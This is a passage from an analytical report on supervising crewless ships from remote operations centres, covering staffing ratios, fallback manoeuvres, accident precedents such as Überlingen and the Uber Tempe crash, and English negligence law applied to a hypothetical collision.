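How the ROC divides the ships between operators also affects how often an alert has to wait. Suppose it employs two operators for six ships, with the original alert rate and handling time. If each operator responds only to their own three ships, they will already be busy when 14% of their alerts arrive. That figure falls below 5% if either operator can respond to any of the six ships, because an alert then waits only when both are busy.

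Sharing has a similar effect in larger centres:

| Operators sharing the ships | Ships | Ships per operator | Chance that an alert finds everyone busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 29% |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 17% |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 10% |

All three centres have six ships per operator, but the chance that no operator is free is almost three times as high at one centre as at another. A regulator that limited only the number of ships per operator would treat the three centres as equally safe.

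Operators who share 18 ships, and may receive an alert from any of them, will know less about each ship and may need more time to understand the situation, a drawback that the percentages don't include. An ROC could reduce this problem by giving every ship a regular operator and a named substitute who briefly checks the ship once or twice an hour.

Spare operators also help least when several ships have trouble at once. In the foggy conditions above, with each ship raising an alert every 20 minutes, 42% of new alerts from six ships would arrive while both of the operators sharing them were busy. The ROC then needs ships that can operate without help for a while.

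### Fallback manoeuvres

A ship still has to act if nobody answers its alert. Porathe argues that the automation should never hand the ship to an unprepared operator. He says it should choose an action, announce it and carry it out unless someone objects in time. Øie and colleagues recommend defining a safe fallback for every critical failure the ship could meet.

Their most drastic proposal is that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the others into their fallback states. The ROC would also have an emergency button that does this for the whole fleet. If ship B's engine fault had counted as a critical event, ship A would have gone into its fallback state before the software could change its route, and the collision might not have happened. But if each of six ships had one critical event a month, the rule would interrupt 36 voyages a month instead of six. After each event,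 the ROC would also have to restart six ships, each possibly in another vessel's way.

A ship most clearly needs a fallback when the connection fails, because even an ROC with plenty of spare staff cannot help it then. In a study of remote navigation on inland waterways, MARIN found that total loss of the data link remains a critical concern. If a vessel has no reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track, MARIN thinks a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse.

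The vision-language system that Christensen and colleagues tested in harbour scenes is meant for the interval between the alert and the takeover. It gives the operator more time without changing the voyage plan.

Some of the models the researchers tested took more than ten seconds to answer. Two ships closing at 30 knots get about 150 metres nearer in that time, so the delay is acceptable when they are two miles apart but far too long at the last moment. The system also works only from camera images. To handle a fast encounter between two ships, it would need radar and a way to predict where the other ship is going. Its developers list a wider range of sensors and short-term replanning as future work. They hope the system will help one operator supervise several vessels, but they tested it with only one vessel.

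The test vessel had another advantage over ship A. Its thrusters could push in any direction, so it could nearly always hold its position. A cargo ship with one propeller and a rudder cannot do this, because it steers badly at low speed and drifts once it has stopped.

### When stopping is dangerous

Slowing down gains little time if the alert comes late. If ship A could drop from 15 knots to five at the moment of the alert, the ships would still be closing at 20 knots, and the operator would have three minutes before the one-mile mark instead of two. A real ship takes several minutes to lose that much speed, so the actual gain would be smaller. With an alert at six miles, slowing down adds up to five minutes.

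Stopping can also mislead the crews of other ships. If a crewed ship has to give way to ship A and turns to pass behind it, its officers expect ship A to keep its course and speed, as the COLREG normally require. If ship A instead stops because its operator has not answered, it may end up in the crewed ship's new path. In a head-on meeting, turning early and clearly to starboard would usually be safer than stopping, because the other ship's officers expect that turn.

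The danger of stopping depends on the place as much as on the traffic. A ship stopped in mid-ocean in calm weather is in little danger. In a narrow channel, it blocks the way for ships that may have no room to go around it, and the COLREG require ships to avoid anchoring there if circumstances allow. The same applies in the one-way lanes that separate traffic in busy waters. In deep water, the anchor may not reach the bottom. A sensible fallback in a channel might be to continue slowly to an anchorage that the operator selected before the voyage.

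The near-grounding of the *Viking Sky* shows how a protective stop can create a worse danger. The cruise ship's generators shut down automatically to prevent damage while the ship was close to a rocky coast, in winds of about 50 knots and only half an hour from sheltered water. The shutdown would have been the right decision in harbour. According to Porathe, the crew had no say in the timing. He argues that they should have had a button to postpone the shutdown and accept the risk to the engines.

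Somebody would have had to be free to press that button. If a crewless ship faced the same choice while its operator was busy with another ship, the software would have to choose between risking the engines and risking the rocks, using rules its designers wrote in advance. The effects of a wrong choice would also last longer, because a crewless ship has no engineers on board to restore power. The *Viking Sky* escaped because its engineers got the generators running again after about half an hour.

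## How courts and investigators have judged people who supervised automation

As of early December 2026, no court has published a judgment about an operator who was supervising several ships when one of them collided. Investigators have examined a few accidents involving small uncrewed vessels, but have published no findings on one person supervising several at once. The closest precedents involve a cruise ship, an air traffic control centre and a self-driving car.

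Safety investigators look for anything that could prevent the next accident, including changes nobody had a legal duty to make, while courts decide whether somebody broke a legal duty. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) does not set out to determine liability, and courts hearing liability cases cannot normally use its reports as evidence. In the United States, a federal statute keeps the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of civil claims for damages, though lawyers may use its investigators' factual reports. If the NTSB finds that someone monitored a vessel inadequately, a claimant still has to prove negligence separately.

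### The Lake Erie collision

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the most detailed official findings in October 2026, on a collision with an uncrewed research craft less than five metres long. On 10 August 2024, the craft was holding its position off Monroe, Michigan, for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) when a 14-metre motor boat ran over it. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the software brought the craft back to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet, but could not assess traffic or avoid a collision.

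A remote pilot ashore was monitoring the craft passively. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) adds that the pilot was working from home and that the craft's navigation cameras were off. The software could not recognise an approaching boat, so it could not alert the pilot. The NTSB found passive monitoring insufficient in an area that recreational boats often used. Because the craft was also hard to see, it effectively had no proper look-out.

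The boat was travelling at about 20 knots, so it covered its last nautical mile in three minutes. If the pilot had seen the boat at that distance, the craft could have moved out of the way, since even at an assumed three knots it would have travelled about 90 metres in one minute. But the waves were three feet high, and a camera so close to the water might not have shown the boat that early.

The boat's operator was slightly injured. He was not using radar, a chart plotter or AIS, the system that broadcasts vessels' positions, and the rules did not require them on a boat of that size. The NTSB concluded that he could not easily have seen the craft, which rose only a foot above the water. Damage to the boat was about $100,000, and the craft, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

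The NTSB addressed two of its six recommendations to the US Coast Guard, three to NOAA and one to the manufacturer, but none to the pilot (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). One recommendation was that NOAA match its remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location, which is a sensible test for larger ships too. Passive monitoring is easier to defend on ship A, whose software was supposed to avoid collisions, but only if the company had good evidence that the software could avoid them in that traffic.

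The United States had no standard for such monitoring at the time. The Coast Guard had drafted guidance in 2020 and had been working on an internal instruction since 2021, but had published neither by the time the NTSB reported. A remote pilot accused of negligence could cite the lack of a standard. The claimant could reply that the general duty to keep a look-out still applied. Swanson mentions a study by a Coast Guard officer who argued that uncrewed vessels were breaching that duty.

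### Other accidents with uncrewed vessels

A similar collision happened in the North Sea on 19 September 2025. The crew transfer vessel *Iceni Legend* was taking people to a wind turbine 25 nautical miles off the English coast when it hit *X18*, an uncrewed survey vessel 4.58 metres long. *X18* sank, but none of the six people on *Iceni Legend* was hurt. According to MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), the sky was clear and the sun was low. Investigators considered whether the vessels were visible to each other and could communicate, and how the rules treat uncrewed craft.

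MAIB has finished its investigation but has not published the final report. Its interim report does not state who was supervising *X18*, how many other vessels that person was supervising, or whether there was an alert. Riviera's *UK government starts investigating CTV autonomous vessel collision* (2025) reports that the operating company, XOcean, had 31 uncrewed vessels, but that does not show how many each person watched. If the final report includes that figure, it could be the first official account of a collision to address the ratio of vessels to operators.

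*Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, published by the British confidential reporting programme CHIRP, may describe the same accident, but it does not name the vessels. According to the report, the larger vessel was heading into the sun's reflection near a wind farm, and its crew did not see the low uncrewed craft.

Another CHIRP case shows how an accident can begin with a decision ashore. According to SuperyachtNews' *CHIRP Report*, the marine team for an uncrewed survey vessel worried about worsening weather, but commercial pressure extended the mission beyond its planned limits. The vessel capsized in busy water on its way back to port. CHIRP asked whether the owners had accepted a higher risk because nobody was aboard. A remote operator could face the same pressure to take on a sixth ship, and a record of the operator's objection would then matter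 a great deal.

CHIRP's *Near miss between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a large number of yachts* describes an incident in a harbour, where sailing vessels surrounded an uncrewed craft and its support vessel as they left a fuelling jetty. Neither had room to manoeuvre safely, so having a crewed vessel alongside did not solve the problem.

These cases are too few to show whether uncrewed vessels collide more often than crewed ones. MAIB received 1,631 accident reports in 2024, according to Pinsent Masons' *MAIB report flags concerns over ‘human watchkeepers’ in maritime industry*. The uncrewed vessels were also so small that they were hard to see, which would rarely be true of a cargo ship.

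### People ashore who watch crewed ships

Coastguards and vessel traffic services already watch many ships at once from shore. According to Marine Industry News' *Grounding of BBC Marmara*, a search and rescue incident distracted watchkeepers at the rescue coordination centre in Stornoway, so they did not intervene before the cargo ship *BBC Marmara* ran aground in Scotland. They were in much the same position as the operator in the six-ship example. But the investigators also criticised the ship's owners and managers, who could not tell whether their controls on alcohol were working.

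In October 2023, the cargo ships *Polesie* and *Verity* collided in a traffic separation scheme in the German Bight. *Verity* sank and five people died (MAIB, *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity*, 2026). MAIB criticised both crews and the traffic service ashore (The Maritime Executive, *UK Report on Fatal 2023 Collision*, 2026).

These watchkeepers could warn a ship by radio but could not steer it, and each ship had its own officers on the bridge. A remote operator who can override the software has more power to prevent a collision, so courts may expect more of them. On a crewless ship, nobody else can correct the operator's mistake.

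### The Royal Majesty grounding

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995 with about 1,500 people aboard. Within about an hour of departure, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, without correcting for wind and current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were accurate. About 34 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt.

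The receiver had given a poor warning when the signal failed. It chirped briefly and then showed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, in small type on its display. The officers checked the ship's position regularly, but they compared the chart with the same GPS receiver that was feeding the autopilot. A separate radio navigation system on the bridge was giving a correct position, but they did not use it as a check.

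The signs were clearer on the last evening. The chief officer mistook one buoy for another. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. He also did not act when look-outs reported lights and discoloured water that did not fit the planned route.

In its 1997 report, the NTSB found that the probable cause of the grounding was the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them adequately, flaws in the design of the bridge system and its operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. It listed inadequate international standards for training officers on such systems, and for designing, installing and testing them, as contributing factors. These were safety findings, and no well-known judgment decided who was legally at fault. Repairs and lost income came to about $7 million. No other ship was involved,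 so there was no collision damage to divide.

The officers had only one ship to watch and many hours to notice the error, and they still missed it. This is strong evidence that regular checks are of little use if they all rely on the same faulty source. If ship A's chart showed the crewed ship in the wrong position, ship A's operator would face the same problem with far less time and no look-out aboard to report that something was wrong. But the case also supports holding individuals to account when they ignore independent evidence. An operator who claimed to have checked a camera without looking at it would be in much the same position as the second officer.

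### Überlingen and the controller at two workstations

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled air traffic there. Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich, but one was resting, so the other was covering two workstations alone.

The two aircraft were flying at the same height on crossing courses, and the controller was in contact with both for about five minutes before they hit. Much of his attention was on a late Airbus that he was guiding towards Friedrichshafen from the second workstation. The main telephone system was down for maintenance and the backup line was faulty, so he also lost time trying to call the airport. A similar fault on ship B's communication link could keep a remote operator busy for longer than the original engine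 problem.

The maintenance had also disabled the visual warning on his radar screen. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before impact and told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, the Russian crew received an automatic onboard warning to climb, and the cargo crew received one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided.

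Germany's air accident investigation bureau reported in 2004 that the immediate causes were the controller's late discovery of the conflict and the Russian crew's decision to keep descending. Among the deeper causes, it found that Skyguide's management had not ensured that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night, and had for years tolerated one controller resting while the other worked alone. It also found that countries and airlines had not properly integrated the onboard warning system into their rules.

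The controller never stood trial. In 2004, he was killed by a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision. Swiss prosecutors charged eight other Skyguide employees, and in September 2007 the district court in Bülach convicted four of negligent homicide and acquitted the other four. Of those convicted, three managers received suspended 12-month prison sentences and the fourth employee received a suspended fine.

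The court convicted the managers for their own conduct rather than simply for the controller's mistake. They had allowed a night-time arrangement that left nobody to help if the workload rose suddenly. The same reasoning would support prosecuting managers after a fatal collision involving ship A, especially if they knew that operators often worked alone. It would be less persuasive if the company had kept a second operator at the next workstation who left without permission.

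Although the criminal courts convicted individual employees, the civil claims from the collision were against the control company, a government and equipment makers. Skyguide and Switzerland compensated many of the families. In 2006, a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Russian airline because Germany remained responsible for control of its airspace and had no valid legal basis for delegating it to a Swiss company. Germany appealed. Spanish courts later held two American makers of the onboard warning system liable to relatives of some of the victims.

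The air traffic controller was responsible from the start for keeping the two aircraft apart, whereas ship A's software was supposed to keep clear of other ships without help. The two situations are therefore most alike in staffing and less alike in what each person should have been watching from minute to minute.

### Tempe and the test driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary.

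According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed hard braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid unnecessary stops. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Uber had also disabled the car's own automatic emergency braking while its test system was driving.

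Vasquez therefore could not have relied on the alert. The NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road, mostly at her phone, and looked up about a second before the impact. It concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her.

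The board also found serious failings at Uber, which had not assessed the risks properly, had done little to supervise its drivers and had no adequate way to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. A camera recorded the drivers, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The board criticised Arizona's oversight of automated testing and noted that Herzberg had been crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

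Uber reached a confidential settlement with members of Herzberg's family within days of the accident. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors in Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The outcome fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone in one respect, because the only person convicted was the one nearest to the automation. But Vasquez had control over whether to watch the road, while the operator in the six-ship example looked away to help ship B, which is part of the job.

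The plea also limits the case's value as a precedent, because no court had to decide at trial whether Uber could reasonably expect one person to stay alert for hours in a car that usually drove itself. The decision not to charge Uber concerned criminal liability and did not establish that the company had met its civil duty of care.

### How the cases compare with ship A

| Case | Time available | Warning | Control over workload | Who paid or was punished |
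|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Erie | About 3 minutes if the pilot had seen the boat a mile away | None about traffic | Details not published | No published ruling on liability |
| *Royal Majesty* | About 34 hours | Brief chirp and small letters on the display | Several officers shared one ship | Ship's side bore repairs and lost income |
| Überlingen | About 5 minutes | Visual warning disabled, audible warning unnoticed | One controller covered two workstations | Four employees convicted; several organisations faced civil claims |
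| Tempe | 5.6 seconds from first detection | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact | Driver controlled phone use, Uber removed the second person | Driver received probation; Uber settled with family members |
| Ship A | 4 minutes to impact, 2 to the latest safe turn | Alert at two miles | One operator had six ships | Hypothetical |

Vasquez was convicted of a crime and the officers on *Royal Majesty* were not, even though they had many hours to find the error and Vasquez had only seconds. Herzberg's death largely explains the difference, since prosecutors could consider homicide charges in Tempe but nobody was hurt on *Royal Majesty*. A collision that only damaged ship A and the crewed ship would not support homicide charges either.

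The reason for the person's inattention is more useful for judging ship A's operator. Vasquez was distracted by a phone that had nothing to do with the car's safety, while the Zurich controller was doing work that Skyguide had left to him alone. An operator who neglects ship A to watch a film would resemble Vasquez, and one who neglects it to stop ship B drifting onto rocks would resemble the controller. No criminal court judged the controller's conduct, because he had died, so his case does not show that the second operator would escape liability.

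Überlingen and Tempe also had different outcomes on company responsibility. A court convicted three of the Skyguide managers who had tolerated an empty workstation, but prosecutors charged nobody for Uber's decision to remove the second person from its test cars. The cases involved different laws and evidence, so neither establishes a general rule that reducing staff is criminal or lawful. A company planning to put six ships under one operator could not safely rely on Uber's outcome, especially if its staff had warned that alerts were going unanswered.

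Evidence of what the supervisor was doing could decide which comparison a court finds more convincing. Investigators used footage from the camera facing Vasquez to measure how often the driver looked away. In the Lake Erie case, The Maritime Executive reports that the craft's video recording was off. An ROC can record which ship's screens an operator opened, when each alert arrived and whether the operator called for help. For ship A, those records could show that the operator was working on ship B throughout the four minutes, and staffing records could show whether anybody else was available.

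## When is an operator negligent for not intervening?

English Admiralty judges often decide whether a master or watch officer should have prevented a collision, and they would probably judge a remote operator in much the same way. The owner of the crewed ship would have to prove that a reasonably competent operator would have acted differently, that there was time to do so, and that this would probably have prevented the collision or reduced the damage. Unless the owner proves all three, a claim based on the operator's negligence fails, though the company may still be liable for its own negligence.

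### What a competent operator would have done

Admiralty judges apply a standard of ordinary competence, usually sitting with two nautical assessors, experienced mariners who advise on seamanship but do not decide the case. In *Denver Maritime Limited v Belpareil AS*, Baker (2024) judged a collision between two bulk carriers at an anchorage off Bangladesh, where the *Belpareil* had dragged its anchor towards the *Kiran Australia*. In the last three minutes, the *Kiran Australia* reduced power to help raise its own anchor and fell back towards the *Belpareil*. The assessors thought a competent master might have done this. Ega Legal's *Denver Maritime Ltd v Belpareil AS* reports that Baker still put 30% of the liability on the *Kiran Australia*, which should have increased its engine speed instead.

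A competent watchkeeper is allowed some time to recognise danger. Teare (2022) divided liability for a 2015 collision near Jebel Ali between the tanker *Alexandra 1*, which should have given way, and the container ship *Ever Smart*. Teare accepted the assessors' allowance of about seven minutes for the *Ever Smart*'s officers to realise that the tanker was not giving way. But the *Ever Smart*'s master had not kept watch on the tanker, although the ships were in sight of each other for 23 minutes on a clear night and the pilot had mentioned a vessel to port. The *Ever Smart* bore 70% of the liability, and Ega Legal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* calls its lack of a look-out a "gross" fault.

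The assessors in collision cases know from experience what an officer can see and do on a bridge. They may be less able to say how quickly a competent operator can grasp an encounter from a screen while supervising five other ships. A judge would probably want evidence from people who have done that work, and there are very few of them.

Whether an operator is negligent also depends on their instructions. The Comité Maritime International points out that an officer using today's automation remains in charge and must monitor it, whereas an autonomous ship's operator may be allowed to stop supervising until the system alerts them. An operator with that permission is not careless merely for looking at another ship. Soyer and colleagues think a control centre would still have some duty to monitor a ship that is sailing itself, at least if the centre can retake control in an emergency.

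### Whether the operator could have intervened

A person is not normally negligent for failing to do what nobody in that position could have done. According to the Comité Maritime International, a remote operator's negligence may be reduced or removed if the ship sends wrong or incomplete information, or if the connection is slow or broken. If a radar error made every display show the crewed ship half a mile from its true position, an operator who watched ship A throughout the four minutes might have had no reason to act.

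In English law, an "inevitable accident" is a loss that reasonable care could not have prevented. An accident can be inevitable for one defendant but not for another. If a ship's alert sounds ten seconds before impact, the operator can do nothing, but the company may have been able to set the alert to sound earlier.

Judges also make allowances for people who must decide in sudden danger. In *The Bywell Castle* (1879), the paddle steamer *Princess Alice* turned across the path of a larger ship on the Thames, and the larger ship made a wrong turn just before the collision. The Court of Appeal did not hold the wrong turn against the larger ship, because the steamer had put it in extreme danger. Baker quotes a later judge, Lord Pearce, who thought that most such cases are a matter of degree, ranging from a foolish act "in the agony of the moment" to the conduct of a person who had plenty of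 opportunity to avoid the danger.

This principle would help an operator who opened ship A's screen with a minute left and turned the wrong way, but not one who had been free for ten minutes and never looked. It would also do little for ship A's owner, because it applies to a danger that somebody else created, and ship A's own software created this one. The officers of the crewed ship have a better claim to it.

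### Whether intervention would have made a difference

Negligence does not create liability for a collision that would have happened anyway. In the Bangladesh case, the *Belpareil* was dragging its anchor while its engine failed to deliver full power. Baker found that by 23:40 the crew should have called for tugs and warned the ships nearby. They first asked for tugs at 00:32, but none came even after the collision at 01:10, so an earlier call would have made no difference.

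The late warning did make a difference. The master of the *Kiran Australia* learned of the engine trouble only at about 00:15. Raising the 220 metres of anchor chain would have taken more than 20 minutes, and he reasonably thought it was too late to do so. Baker found that if the master had been warned by 23:40, he would probably have raised the anchor and moved away.

If nobody else is on duty, an operator's failure to call a colleague makes no difference, like the *Belpareil* crew's failure to call for tugs that would never have come. Failing to warn the crewed ship by radio could be more serious. Under IMO's MASS Code, a remote control station should be able to communicate through the ship, and a short call takes much less time than taking control. The assessors in the *Ever Smart* case acknowledged that radio contact can make a collision situation worse, but if the operator has no time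 to take control, a warning may be the only useful step.

An intervention can also matter if it would only have reduced the damage. Teare held that the *Ever Smart* should have slowed down substantially four minutes before impact. Slowing down might not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced its force.

A collision may therefore still be preventable after the last safe moment to turn. Suppose a colleague had taken over ship A in 2.9 minutes, the average that masters estimated for an emergency call to the bridge. The ships would then have been about 0.55 miles apart. On the same simplified geometry as before, a 30-degree turn at that distance gives a clearance of about 0.14 miles, or 260 metres, less any clearance lost while ship A responds to its rudder. No competent officer would plan to pass that close at sea, but it might be enough to avoid a collision. The claimant has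 to show only that it probably would have been enough, which would require a simulation of the two ships.

### Which operator is the yardstick?

A remote operator could be judged against the standard expected of an officer watching a single ship. Officers on a crewed ship have no way of knowing how many other ships an autonomous ship's operator is supervising, and the MASS Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones. Soyer and colleagues propose amending the law to require a remote look-out to be, as far as practicable, no less extensive than one kept by a crew on board.

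English law sometimes holds people to a standard they cannot reach. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal judged a learner driver by the standard of a competent, experienced one, partly because drivers have to be insured. An operator supervising six ships could not meet such a standard for all of them at once, however hard they worked. But the reasoning about insurance applies better to a shipowner than to an employee ashore.

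It is fairer to compare the individual with a reasonable operator supervising six ships. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. Most of the Court of Appeal based the standard of care on the post the doctor held and did not lower it for inexperience. Lord Justice Mustill added that if an emergency forces someone to do too many things at once, a court should not lightly treat a mistake in one of them as negligence. The operator who was dealing with ship B when ship A's alert sounded was in that position.

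A standard based on a reasonable operator with the same workload becomes less demanding as the workload rises. A reasonable operator with twelve ships would miss more than an operator with six, and fewer of those misses would count as negligence. If this were the only test, a company could reduce its liability by giving each operator more ships, and the owners of other ships would bear the cost.

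The court could instead compare the whole arrangement, including the software, alerts and staffing, with a well-designed one. An American decision on tugs, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), supports looking beyond usual industry practice. The tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeal court held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt available equipment. A company could not defend assigning six ships to one operator merely by showing that its competitors did the same.

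This approach has its own weakness, since someone can nearly always describe a better system after an accident. It also needs a benchmark, and remote operations centres have no established one. Without a benchmark, a court could treat every failure of the system as negligence, which would in effect be strict liability.

It is best to judge the operator and the company by different standards. A judge could compare the operator with a reasonable person in the same job, and ask whether the company's arrangement for supervising the ship protected it about as well as a competent watch officer on board would have. Overload could then excuse the operator but not the company that caused it. English law allows this because the company has its own duty of care.

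The crewed ship's lawyers would have to challenge both the operator's conduct and the staffing from the start. Baker refused to consider criticisms of the *Kiran Australia*'s earlier conduct because the other side's lawyers had not put them to its master in cross-examination or pursued them in closing. If the crewed ship's lawyers concentrated on the operator's last four minutes, they could lose even though the staffing was indefensible.

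### Mistakes made before the alert

An operator who could not have intervened at the last moment may still have been careless earlier. For example, English courts can find a driver who fell asleep at the wheel negligent for continuing to drive after feeling drowsy.

Courts limit how far back they will look. Teare cites Lord Sumner's view that events which merely lead up to a collision are its "antecedents" and should not directly affect the result. In *The Volute* (1922), one ship changed course without the required signal, and the other then wrongly increased speed. The House of Lords held both to blame because no clear line separated the two mistakes. A roster drawn up months before a collision may be more than an antecedent, because it is still in force when the alert sounds and nobody is free to answer it.

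Silencing an alert without reading it is the clearest fault an operator can commit before failing to intervene. Checking the cause takes only a moment, and not checking may lead directly to a collision. But if operators routinely silenced alerts because nearly all were false, and their managers knew, the company would share the blame for not correcting the alerts or the habit.

Failing to call for relief is also a strong ground for finding negligence if somebody was available. In *Wilsher*, Lord Justice Glidewell said that an inexperienced doctor will often meet the standard of care by asking a superior for help. Likewise, an operator who can see that ship B will need attention for 20 minutes should ask a colleague to watch the other five ships before one of them raises an alert.

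Accepting too many ships is the weakest ground for finding an ordinary employee negligent. Unlike a drowsy driver, who can pull over, an operator who walks out mid-shift leaves six ships unsupervised. The ground is stronger against a senior master who helped set the number of ships per operator, or who volunteered for a sixth ship after seeing that five were already too many.

Approving a bad route can cause an accident much later. The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* grounded on an uncharted shoal while leaving Xiamen on 18 May 2011. According to UK P&I Club's *CMA CGM Libra*, the judge found that the ship's defective passage plan had caused the master's decision to leave the marked fairway. The plan should have included the danger that many depths in the approaches were less than the charts showed. In *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021), the UK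 Supreme Court held that negligent passage planning can make a ship unseaworthy.

The dispute was about cargo owners' contributions to the costs of the accident, so it did not settle the law on collisions. But it shows that a planning mistake can remain a legal cause after the master makes a further decision. If ship A's master approved a plan that left no room to turn in a busy strait, the approval could be negligent even if nobody could have corrected the course in the last four minutes. The approval would matter much less if the software later departed from a safe plan and steered towards the crewed ship.

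### The MASS Code as evidence of the standard

Breaching the voluntary MASS Code is not negligence in itself, but a court can treat the Code as evidence of what competent operators and companies do. The *Libra* case offers a precedent. Clyde & Co, the law firm that acted for the cargo owners, reports in *Supreme Court Decision on the “CMA CGM LIBRA”* (2021) that the trial judge measured the passage plan against IMO's 1999 guidelines for voyage planning. TT Club's *Legal eagle* identifies these as resolution A.893(21), and the MASS Code refers to the same resolution for voyage plans developed by software.

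The 1999 guidelines were better established than the MASS Code is now. SOLAS, a binding treaty, requires masters to take the guidelines into account when planning voyages, and seafarers had used them for more than a decade before the *Libra* grounded. The Code has been in effect only since July 2026, and very few people have worked under it. A judge would probably give the Code more weight if the ship's flag State had applied it to that ship, and less if the ship was outside its scope.

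The wording of each provision also matters. It is easy to check whether a master approved a voyage plan, or whether a workstation could pass ship A's alerts to another workstation. "Ample time" is much less precise, and "always be able and prepared to take over" could describe a duty that no operator of six ships can perform. A court is unlikely to find an individual negligent merely for failing to meet that standard. Other provisions, such as the one that watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep people attentive, concern the company more directly.

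Following a code can also be a defence. In the *Quantum Clothing* case (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that ordinary employers could rely for years on an official code's limit for factory noise, even though some workers lost hearing at levels below it. Two companies that knew more about the risk lost that protection earlier. A shipping company that met every provision of the MASS Code would have a good argument that it took reasonable care, but the argument would be much weaker if its records showed that alerts regularly went unanswered.

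### Four versions of the collision

The results below are likely under English law, assuming the company owns ship A and employs the operator, the information on the screen was correct unless stated otherwise, and the operator made no earlier mistake. In the last version, the alert again sounds at two miles while the operator is busy with ship B.

| Version | Operator | Company | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
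| Alert at six miles, operator free | Negligent | Liable for the operator's negligence | High for both |
| Alert at two miles, operator busy with ship B | Probably not negligent | Probably liable for its own negligence | Moderate for the operator, lower for the company |
| No alert | Probably not negligent | Could go either way | Fairly high for the operator, low for the company |
| Operator had reported overload and been told to continue | Very unlikely to be negligent | Negligent, and probably liable | High on negligence, moderate on causation |

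If the alert comes at six miles, the operator has ten minutes before ship A must turn, so even a three-minute takeover leaves plenty of time. Rule 14 of the COLREG requires ship A to turn as well, even if the operator is waiting for the crewed ship to act. The crewed ship's officers have the same amount of time and would probably bear part of the blame. The *Ever Smart* case suggests that a ship without a proper look-out can bear the larger share even when the other ship also broke the rules.

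If the alert comes at two miles and the operator needs one minute to leave ship B safely and 2.9 minutes to take over ship A, six seconds remain before impact, and a judge would very probably excuse them. But if a trained operator can take over in 20 seconds, this operator could have spent the same minute leaving ship B and still turned ship A with 40 seconds to spare before the one-mile mark. The case could therefore be decided by simulator evidence on how quickly trained operators take over, or by evidence of whether the operator could safely have left ship B sooner.

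It is easier to prove that the company was negligent than that its negligence caused the collision. The company should have foreseen that two ships might need attention at once, and it had nobody available to help the operator. But it could argue that a second operator would also have acted too late, or that no earlier warning was possible because the software changed course only two miles from the other ship. The claimant could reply that a late turn would still have avoided the collision, or that the company should not have let the software turn towards a ship at that distance without confirmation.

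If the system gave no alert, an operator who was allowed to rely on alerts and was busy with ship B would normally have had no reason to look at ship A. The operator could still be negligent if they skipped a scheduled check that would have shown the danger, or ignored a radio call from the crewed ship.

Whether the company was negligent depends on what it knew about the software. If trials had shown that the software sometimes missed oncoming ships, relying on its alerts was probably negligent. Investigators of the Lake Erie collision similarly criticised passive monitoring because the craft's software could not recognise traffic. If the company had tested the system thoroughly and found no such weakness, it might not be liable for negligence, and the claimant would have to seek compensation from the software maker.

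An operator who reports being overloaded has done what a competent person should do. They would still have to respond as well as they could, and the report would not excuse ignoring ship A if ship B could wait. If the operator was also the master, the company's lawyers might ask why the operator did not use a master's authority to put some of the ships into a fallback state. The company would struggle to sustain that argument if it had just told the master to continue.

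The report makes it very difficult for the company to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. But a message sent ten minutes before the collision, naming the two ships that needed attention, is much stronger evidence than a general complaint about long shifts a month earlier. The claimant would still have to prove that relief would have arrived in time to make a difference.

### Who has to prove what

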